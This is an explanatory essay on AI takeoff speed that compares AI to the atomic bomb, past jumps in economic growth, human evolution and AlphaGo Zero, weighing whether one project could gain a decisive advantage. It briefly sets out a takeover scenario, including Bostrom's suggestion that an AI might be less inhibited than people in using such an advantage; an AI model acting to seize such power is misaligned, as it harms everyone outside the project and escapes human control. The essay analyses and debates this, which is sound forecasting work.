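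The project then grew quickly. The United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, in the dollars of the time. Most of the work was industrial. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which a uranium bomb needs, and separating it took about 60% of the budget. Engineers tried several separation methods at once and realised only late in the war that they could use them one after another, each at the stage where it worked best. The project also made plutonium in reactors, which was cheaper, but a plutonium bomb was much harder to design. The first uranium bomb and the first plutonium bomb were finished within three days of each other.

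People inside the project saw years of gradual progress with many setbacks. They could follow the amount of separated uranium and the list of unsolved problems, and by 1945 they expected a bomb. Outsiders who followed the power of explosives would have had no warning of the jump, because there were no weaker nuclear weapons before the first test in July 1945.

Secrecy also misled the American scientists working on the bomb. They feared that Germany would get it first, not knowing that the German leadership had decided against an all-out project in 1942 and that the United States had no near-peer competitor.

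### The rivals' bombs

Ord counts attempts by all five major powers of the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Only the United States made a very large commitment. Japan had about 100 researchers. The Soviet Union gave its programme a much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941, and when it resumed the work in 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

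In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists when each country first had a fission bomb and when it first had a fusion bomb, a much more powerful weapon that gets part of its energy from joining light nuclei.

| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First fusion bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
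| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

Spies helped keep the Soviet lag short. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project's British team, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. A common estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The uranium that Soviet forces found in Germany mattered about as much. The head of the Soviet programme said it brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year.

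British scientists had been ahead of the Americans on the theory and had worked on the Manhattan Project, but Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. The difference probably came more from the money and priority each government gave its project than from what its scientists knew.

### Why the monopoly did not become domination

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but at first it had few bombs. According to the official numbers the US Department of Energy released in 1993, it had 2 in 1945 and 13 in 1947 (DOE 1993). Researchers had previously used higher estimates. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* and CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* both give 32 bombs for 1947. The Soviet numbers below come from CNDP and may also be too high.

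| Year | US stockpile | Soviet stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |

By 1952 the Soviet Union had about as many bombs as the United States had had in 1948, so it was still four years behind. The American stockpile had doubled about four times since then and was about seventeen times as large as the Soviet one. The Soviet Union remained independent despite being this far behind in both time and number of bombs.

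Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in these years, or could have gained one. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who proposed attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it could build a bomb. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly. An agency of the United Nations would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin expected his opponents to outvote him and rejected the plan.

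Bostrom suggests that people with such an advantage might not use it because they have moral objections, are unsure what would happen, or prefer not to risk what they already have for the chance of more. He thinks an AI might be less inhibited. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to this part of his book, readers disagreed about whether the United States could have won a war against the Soviet Union. One thought it could have attacked with its first few bombs and quickly replaced them. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

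The official figures support the sceptic's argument for the first years. The United States built seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, so it could not have quickly replaced any it used. The argument is weaker for 1949, when the country built 123. An attack might have succeeded by then, but the Soviet Union was about to test its own bomb.

The Baruch Plan had wide support for a while. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes a summary by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who find that such support can be "tenuous and cynical" and that secrecy may do harm. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would raise the risk of war between great powers. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate as long as it can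 trust the other to do so, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The events of 1946 suggest that trust can be very hard to establish when one side already has the weapon.

### Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff

Bostrom uses the bomb and five other technologies from the Cold War to estimate how far behind the second AI project is likely to be. He gives the following approximate lags between the first superpower and the second:

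- fission bomb: 49 months
- fusion bomb: 36 months
- satellite launch: 4 months
- human spaceflight: 1 month
- intercontinental missile: 4 months
- missile with several separately aimed warheads: 60 months

The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb fits the Soviet test of November 1955, not the 1953 date in the earlier table. The 1955 test used a more advanced design, so the lag depends on which test counts as the first.

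He then compares these lags with the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible. In three of his six cases, a leader with a six-month takeoff would have finished before the second project started.

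Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. Suppose takeoff lasts a year. An AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become a superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence in month 12, while its rival's AI will not be doing most of the work of improving itself until month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive advantage.

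The atomic bomb fits the first part of his argument well. The United States took about three years to build one once it was fully committed, less than the 49-month lag, and finished before any other country. But being the only country with the bomb for four years did not let it dominate the world. To do that, the leader must also gain enough power during the lag and be willing to use it.

Christiano, who contributed a reply to Grace's guide, thinks that most new technologies spread before any small group can dominate, because a small group usually earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it, and the rest of the world can do far more research. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He accepts that in wartime one country or alliance may keep a technology to itself. The Manhattan Project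 was an example, and it employed about 130,000 people at its peak, so it is better evidence about what a government could do than about what a small company could do.

### Secrecy, rivals and self-improvement in AI

Ord warns against assuming that other technologies will develop as the bomb did. Competing national programmes developed the bomb, whereas he expects more companies and perhaps open academic research to be involved in other technologies. He does not expect the same arms race, because the world is not close to total war and the new technologies are not themselves weapons. With more projects working from shared knowledge, the typical lag might be shorter than four years.

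In 2014, Bostrom thought an AI project might be easier to hide than a bomb project, because an ordinary software company could serve as cover and an AI would have no unhappy employees for rivals to bribe. But he assumed that AI research needed only a personal computer, and training a leading system now takes a large data centre, which is harder to conceal. A leak would also probably shorten the lag much more for AI than it did for the bomb. A rival who steals a bomb design must still build reactors and separation plants, whereas a rival who steals a finished AI system can run it as soon as it has enough suitable computers.

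The most important difference from AI is that a bomb does not help anyone build the next bomb. The American stockpile grew only as fast as factories could produce plutonium and enriched uranium. AI systems can help with AI research, so a lead in AI might grow faster.

There is a nuclear analogy for this too, and Grace points out that people often confuse it with the jump in explosive power. Yudkowsky compares AI to a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor, which changes from almost inert to extremely active as workers add material. If each fission causes 0.99 further fissions on average, a single fission leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes 1.01, the number of fissions in each generation grows about 20,000-fold over a thousand generations. A 2% increase in the average therefore turns a shrinking reaction into a growing one. For AI to behave this way, each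 improvement would have to lead to more than one further improvement of the same size.

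## Early humans, farming and industry: changes in the growth rate

An economy resembles AI in that its output helps to produce more output. Larger and richer societies have more people thinking up ideas and more resources for trying them out. Over the long run, this has made the world economy grow far faster than it once did. Economists disagree about whether the growth rate rose in a few large steps or continuously.

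### Hanson's three growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised until late 2000) argued for large steps in the growth rate. Hanson started from a history of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long estimated Stone Age output from population, assuming that people living near subsistence multiply faster when output per person is slightly higher. Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier times he used newer population estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

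He then looked for a few exponential curves that would together reproduce this history. Each curve is a growth mode with its own fixed doubling time. A fast mode can exist for a long time before it is noticeable in total output. Suppose a new kind of production makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while the rest doubles every 900. The new kind needs about 150 years to match the rest, and total growth hardly changes for most of that time.

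Adding the curves together worked only with four curves, and one of them, which doubled every 58 years, had no obvious meaning. Hanson therefore combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* by the formula (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. When *a* is large, the total follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is abrupt. When *a* is close to zero, the modes depend on each other and the switch is gradual. With this formula, three modes were enough, and the average error was 1.7%. He added the growth of the largest animal brains as a fourth, earlier mode for comparison.

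| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | over 9.2 |

The value of *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which is consistent with two ways of life that competed for the same land. It is 0.094 for the change to industry, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farmers with better tools. On this fit, the industrial transition was only half complete in 2020. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he expected the doubling time to fall slowly towards 6.3 years.

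In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimated that the transition to farming took a few millennia and the transition to industry a few centuries. Each took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Neither began with a sudden rise in output. In both, the growth rate jumped without a jump in invention, the reverse of what happened with the *Great Eastern*.

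The archaeological evidence is consistent with longer transitions. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says his model implies smooth acceleration from around 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago. A burst of human creativity 50,000 years ago, which many researchers once believed in, would count against the model. He cites finds that make such a burst less likely, including evidence of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought. The finds support gradual change, which also fits other models.

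### A doubling time of two weeks

The three speed-ups in the table are similar, and Hanson used them as a sample of what the next one might be. The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days. If the next mode speeds up growth by a factor of 246, as farming did, the doubling time would fall to 9 days. With the other two factors, 152 and 144, it would be 15 or 16 days. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

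The narrow range depends on the formula. The plain sum of four curves fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but it splits the rise of industry into two smaller speed-ups. Extrapolating it in the same way gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years. The 2008 article says that an economy doubling every 15 years would speed up by 60 to 250 times and so double every week to a month, but those factors give three weeks to three months. Hanson's range requires starting from the industrial doubling time of about six years that the model predicts, which the world has not reached.

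His dates are much less certain than his growth rates. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many as the brain mode did, the date is 2072. He tested the method by fitting it to data up to 1900 only. The preferred formula still gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, but it put the transition forty years too late and predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold.

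By Hanson's formula, output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The model has therefore overestimated growth so far this century, although it underestimated twentieth-century growth when fitted to earlier data.

Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) also describes a hypothetical new transition as gradual as the industrial one. World growth would rise from 6% in 2040 to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. People would have about five years between the first ambiguous sign and an unrecognisable economy.

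This transition narrowly counts as a fast takeoff by the definition Christiano later proposed. On the yearly figures, output first doubles within a single year in 2045. It grows by about 97% over the four years before that, just short of the doubling that would make the takeoff slow. Hanson's forecast for the world as a whole is therefore more abrupt than Christiano's, although people often group him with those who expect gradual change, and he does expect it for individual projects.

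### Why nobody owned industry

Hanson disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about whether rapid growth would come from one actor or many. He draws an analogy with industry, which needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and thousands of people to run it. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that a powerful thing called industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might wrongly picture an object that one blacksmith could forge and use to rule his town.

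Hanson thinks that superintelligence is similar. He regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many separate skills, so one project could not pull ahead at everything by improving a single part. He calls the opposite idea a local explosion, in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world within weeks. Such a project would have to innovate faster than everybody else combined, while the others keep selling one another their improvements. Hanson and Yudkowsky have long disputed whether innovation comes in many small pieces, and AlphaGo Zero later became a test case for the question.

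Farming and industry fit Hanson's view in that no inventor kept the method secret. Both spread over centuries or longer. Industry began in Britain and the Netherlands, then reached the rest of Europe and later Japan.

Past transitions did produce leaders, though, because a jump in the growth rate turns a small head start into a large lead. A country that starts fifty years late in an economy doubling every 15 years is about a tenth the size it would otherwise be. If the economy doubled every two weeks, a region that started six months late would be 13 doublings behind, a factor of about 8,000. Trade would shrink this gap, since a region growing that fast would need to buy materials and parts from elsewhere. But Hanson's argument is much stronger against a small project outgrowing the world in secret than against a bloc of countries doing so openly.

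### One accelerating curve

The rival reading is that growth has been a single process that has always been speeding up, rather than a series of separate modes. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) models world output since 10,000 BC this way. In its equation the growth rate is *s* × *y*ᴮ, where *y* is output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and the curve is hyperbolic in the broad sense, like the one for warships. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

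At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Output doubled in the 19 years to 2019. If the equation held exactly from there, the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years, ending in 2060. Roodman's median date is earlier, 2047, because his curve is fitted to the whole of history and implies faster growth than has occurred recently.

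Infinite output is impossible, as Roodman says. He suggests reading the result as a sign that output may yet rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse by destroying something it depends on. The method has a poor record when taken literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to around 1% a year.

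Ordinary economics can explain why growth might accelerate and then stop accelerating. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Because many people can use the same idea at once, this feedback could speed up growth. It ended in rich countries because families had fewer children as incomes rose. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change in family size, added to standard theories of growth, explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth in income per person in leading economies over the last 150.

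The choice between Hanson and Roodman affects what a forecaster should watch for. On Hanson's reading, growth can look steady until a new mode that is already present becomes large enough to matter. On Roodman's, acceleration is normal and the steadiness of the last century or two needs explaining. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano uses the accelerating curve to estimate when growth will speed up. Someone who knew only that the economy doubled every 4,000 years could have timed the industrial revolution fairly well by predicting that it would come a few doublings later. By the same rule, in something like 20 to 80 years the economy will be doubling every few years.

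### Two estimates and a paragraph

Both readings depend on numbers that are partly guesswork. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined the sources, including archaeological datasets that he thought economists had not analysed before. An influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer had supported the accelerating curve. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the paper's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came originally from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found good evidence that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but almost none that this continued an older trend.

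Christiano disagreed in a long reply to Garfinkel, though he accepted the main complaint about the data. A 50% error in the population of the year 1 would undermine the usual estimate that growth was faster in the next fifteen centuries than in the ten thousand years before, and he thought real errors could easily be larger. But removing bad data does not help Hanson's reading either. Three separate exponentials have many more parameters than one accelerating curve, so they ought to fit better, yet Christiano thought they fitted the reliable period after 1500 very badly. He suspected that people believe in distinct revolutions mainly because of the stories they have learned about them.

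Errors in the population estimates have a limited effect on Hanson's average growth rates. His figure for hunting rests on just two estimates from before 10,000 BC, but they are nearly nine doublings apart, so if one were wrong by a factor of two, the average doubling time would change by only about an eighth. Two estimates are not enough to tell whether growth was steady in between or came in bursts and collapses.

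Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, objects that ratios of growth rates mislead when the starting rate is near zero. In Hanson's figures, hunting economies grew by about 0.0003% a year and farming ones by 0.08%, a 246-fold speed-up that added less than a tenth of a percentage point. The move from farming to an economy that doubles every 15 years added about 4.6 points. If the next transition added another 4.6 points, the world economy would grow by a little over 9% a year and double every eight years. If growth instead sped up by the same ratio as in that move, about 60 times, the economy would double every three months.

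Neither rule has much support, since the differences themselves have grown from one transition to the next. Human history offers only two transitions, so the sensible conclusion is that another jump in the growth rate is possible but its size is nearly unknown. Holden Karnofsky takes a more generous view in *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but thinks that if they do, Hanson's doubling time of two weeks or less is a reasonable best guess. He also repeats Hanson's argument that even if the economy doubled only every two years in the next mode, and the mode lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would be over in forty years.

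### A gain in output and a gain in growth

Economists call a one-time gain in output a level effect and a permanently higher growth rate a growth effect. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and a new machine spreads through it over ten years, making it 10% more productive. Growth rises to about 4% for those ten years and then returns to 3%, but the economy stays 10% larger than it would have been. If growth had stayed at 4%, the economy would also be 10% larger after ten years, but 62% larger after fifty.

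Most inventions have level effects because each improves only part of the economy. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, farming, mining, energy, transport, communications and construction each account for a small share of activity in rich countries. Even very advanced nanotechnology would do little more than cut the capital costs of manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output. A steady stream of such gains produces steady growth. Electricity and computers were part of that stream, and Hanson finds no lasting change in the world growth rate attributable to either.

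The growth rate rises only if the stream speeds up and stays faster. Hanson thinks machines that could do nearly all human work would have this effect. Wages make up around two thirds of income in rich countries, and a shortage of workers limits how fast everything else can expand, because people take about twenty years to raise and train. Factories could make machine workers as fast as they were needed. He expected these workers to be software copies of human brains, but the argument applies to any AI with the same abilities.

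AI that does research would add to the stream of inventions directly, but this might not raise growth permanently. If AI multiplied the world's research effort by ten and then stayed at that size, growth would jump and probably fade again, since evidence over the last century suggests that each further advance takes more research than the one before. The higher rate would last if the number of AI researchers kept growing because income from their discoveries funded more of them. This would restore the old feedback loop, in which more people produced more ideas and those ideas supported more people, but with AI researchers as the growing population.

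Hal Finney, a programmer who posted Hanson's 2004 essay to a mailing list, noticed that Hanson had written elsewhere that economies take a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer. Hanson had concluded that one invention was unlikely to push the world quickly into very high growth, and Finney asked how another computer technology could do so. The essay contains a partial answer. Computers had mostly helped people with their work, which raised the value of labour and left it scarce, whereas a machine that replaces people removes that scarcity. But employers would still have to reorganise their firms around the machine, and reorganising was what took so long with computers.

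Many economists expect AI to have only a modest level effect. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that it would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over by the saving on each task. The calculation excludes any growth effect because it counts savings on existing work but not discoveries that AI might make. It also relied on experiments with AI systems much weaker than today's.

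Others doubt that productivity grows exponentially. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that it rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. An economy that adds 2 units a year grows by 2% when its level is 100 and by 1% when its level is 200. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, confirm the result and find that professional forecasters also expect the additive pattern. If they are right, even Hanson's industrial mode is not exponential, and the growth rate should fall unless the yearly increase gets larger. Philippon finds that the yearly increase did get larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so his model also has jumps in the growth rate, though far smaller ones than Hanson's.

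### From apes to humans

Many people who expect a fast takeoff consider early humans, which the table lists as one mode among several, the most important case. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. Chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours only a few million years ago, live much as they did then, while humans have reached the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that there is a threshold between chimpanzees and humans beyond which a moderate increase in brainpower brings an enormous increase in ability. If AI systems have a similar threshold, their developers could cross it by adding more of what they already have.

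Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving more offspring, not for building a civilisation. Being slightly better at science or technology does little for a chimpanzee's number of offspring, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them could go unselected for millions of years. When the environment changed and these skills began to increase reproductive success, the skills improved suddenly, although reproductive success itself rose smoothly. Developers select for useful AI at every step, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

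In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo called this answer plausible but "far from fully convincing". He split it into two claims. He gave a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI.

Ngo's doubts about the chimpanzees come from how culture works. Learning from others is useful only if people copy accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about 10 learners on average; at 95% it survives for 20, and at 99% for 100. Small improvements in memory or attention could therefore suddenly make culture more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for it all along. Ngo gave a 40% chance that this is the main reason other animals lack culture.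 He gave 45% to an explanation closer to Christiano's, that culture benefits groups while evolution acts mostly on individuals, and 15% to cultural skills simply being complicated to evolve.

His doubts about developers come partly from history. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a sceptical book about an early version of them, and the field could overlook another powerful idea. If good ideas are more useful when computers are more powerful, an idea that goes unnoticed for ten years while computing gets cheaper might also cause a bigger jump than if it had been tried early. Developers may also be unable to select for the abilities they want. They might train systems on whatever they can measure and hope that other abilities follow, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to predict text.

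One commenter multiplied Ngo's two probabilities and asked why he was not 85% confident that Christiano was wrong, when he had made only a small update towards a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that the more they divided the question, the less sure he was that they were still arguing about the right thing. Another commenter thought Ngo had set the standard for developers too high, because they only have to look for useful improvements, not find every one, and evolution was not looking for intelligence or culture at all. This seems the better objection. A developer who misses an idea can also be overtaken by a rival who finds it, whereas evolution had no rival process selecting apes for scientific ability.

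*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also argues that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. It opposes the argument that evolution slowly built brains that could learn much faster than evolution could, and that AI training will likewise produce something that improves itself much faster than training improves it.

Hanson agrees that something important changed with humans, but he attributes it to how knowledge accumulates rather than to the power of a single mind. In his view, the mental equipment of humans is not very different from that of other primates, but the difference was enough to let people pass on their discoveries and outcompete other primates. His data fit this explanation better than a leap in individual ability. After the ancestors of humans appeared, their population took nearly two million years to grow from about 10,000 to about 4 million.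 The population growth rate was much higher than that of apes, but growth was still very slow at first.

AI may inherit much of this advantage. Systems trained on human writing start with a large part of what people have passed on, so they do not have to repeat the two million years. They can also copy one another without error. By Ngo's arithmetic, a chain of perfect copies never breaks, and whatever one system learns can go to all its copies at once. That could greatly speed up the growth of knowledge for everyone who has such systems, but it would give one project a lead only if that project kept what its systems learned to itself.

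## AlphaGo Zero: rapid gains in one domain

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player can have more than 300 moves to choose from, and a game often lasts hundreds of moves, so a computer cannot try every continuation. In October 2017 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random moves. After three days of training, it could beat the program that had defeated one of the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero soon became evidence in the debate about takeoff speed because one team had made a large gain very quickly.

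### Learning Go from its rules

DeepMind's earlier Go programs began by imitating human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without them.

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. In each simulation, it repeatedly chooses the move with the highest value of *Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*). *Q* is the move's average estimated result so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often the search has tried any move from that position, and *c* is a constant. The search at first favours moves with a high probability from the network, and later favours moves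 with high average results.

The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network can learn from it. The program plays against itself using the search, and training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highest and its estimate of who will win towards the actual result. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. A new version replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them. The program improved its play but not its training method, which DeepMind's engineers had fixed beforehand.

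In its first training run, which lasted three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. DeepMind also trained a network with the same architecture on human games. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day.

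AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Training took far more computing power, but DeepMind never said how many machines played the training games. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, a report on rebuilding the program at Facebook, suspect that playing these games used the largest share of the training computation. If a game lasts 200 moves, 29 million games at 0.4 seconds a move add up to about 73 years of play. DeepMind must have had around 670 games running at once to finish them in 40 days.

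### Four programs in two years

The Elo scale measures playing strength from game results. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. DeepMind rated its programs in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move.

| Program | Made its name in | Elo rating | Gain | Hardware for play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | – | 176 GPUs |
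| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Zero made the smallest gain of the three. Measured between these dates, the programs gained about 120 points a month, then 110, then 36. Master already had the same network design, training algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-designed features. So most of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee had happened by January 2017. In DeepMind's tests, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Together these gains roughly equal the gap between Lee and Master.

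Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and took another 30 years to become superhuman. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power made little difference between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method let programs use it. The hardware behind the page's data also varies enormously, according to the page. At one event in 2014 the programs ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo's 2015 match used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

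The first AlphaGo was well above earlier programs. On the ratings chart published with DeepMind's announcement (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), the older program Crazy Stone is at about 1,900, some 1,200 points below AlphaGo Fan. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage quotes the president of the British Go Association calling the first win a "large, sudden jump in strength" and asks how sudden it really was. Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend as of 2011 and predicted superhuman play four years later. He was only a year off, but progress slowed after his forecast, and a forecast made in 2015 would probably have given a later date.

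More hardware explains part of that first step. In *Performance Trends in AI*, Constantin (2017) points out that in the AlphaGo team's data, exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in Elo. The hardware used during play cannot explain the step from Lee to Master, since Master used a twelfth as many TPUs. Training hardware is harder to rule out. In December 2017, DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, took eight hours to reach the level that AlphaGo Zero had reached in three days. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play its training games, but without the matching figure for AlphaGo Zero, it is impossible to tell how much of the speed-up came from a better method.

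The ratings therefore show a jump, then about fifteen months of very fast progress, then a slowdown. That looks more like several invention jumps close together than a lasting rise in the rate of progress, though four programs are too few to be sure. There was no jump within AlphaGo Zero's training run. Each new version was only slightly better than the last, and the learning curve rose smoothly from random to superhuman play in a few days.

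### One large advance as evidence

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program as evidence against Hanson. He argued that Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge to limit how fast AI could improve, yet AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of knowledge about Go and played better as a result. He also argued that Hanson's view implied a single laboratory would not get far ahead, because it would need components from many other companies. He stressed the "sheer speed of capability gain", noting that in two years programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without anything like an AI redesigning itself. He admitted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that lets a program learn from itself, but thought Hanson's view should still have predicted slower progress.

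Hanson replied that computer science already has many simple tools that are superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He doubted that any small set of such tools could do most of the work in the world economy, because people usually solve real problems with complicated combinations of tools.

Hanson's broader argument is about what he calls lumpiness. In *How Different AGI Software*, a 2016 post about the first AlphaGo, he says that innovations are lumpy when the gain for a given effort varies widely, so a single one can make a big difference to a product. Suppose a field has 100 units of progress to find. If they come as 100 equal advances, a team that finds one early is one unit ahead. If three advances are worth 30 units each, a team that finds one of those is 30 units ahead until the others find it too. Hanson thinks most value in innovation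 comes from many small advances, in AI as elsewhere, and that AI would have to be unusually lumpy for one team to get far ahead of the others.

In March 2018 Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a large earthquake. One big earthquake should not much change estimates of how often earthquakes of each size occur, and the same goes for one big advance in AI. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence for changing the estimates.

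Suppose one theory gives a 10% chance each year of an advance this large, and a lumpier theory gives 30%. Seeing one in a given year triples the odds in favour of the lumpier theory, and seeing one in each of two years multiplies them by nine. Someone who began at ten to one against the lumpier theory would be at a little over three to one against it after the first advance and close to even after the second. A year without one would lower the odds in its favour by about a fifth. So Hanson is right that one case is not decisive, but it is still evidence, as some of his readers objected at the time. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Master could arguably count as two lumps in a row, but one team made both for one game, so they are much weaker evidence than two advances in separate fields.

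In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson was willing to call AlphaGo a lump, but said it was no lumpier than other advances in the previous 70 years of computing.

### The citation test

Hanson also proposed using existing citation data to test whether progress in machine learning is lumpier than in other fields. Larger advances tend to receive more citations, so lumpier progress should concentrate citations on fewer papers. Researchers had already found that dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year puts the distributions for most fields on the same curve. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would lie close to that curve too.

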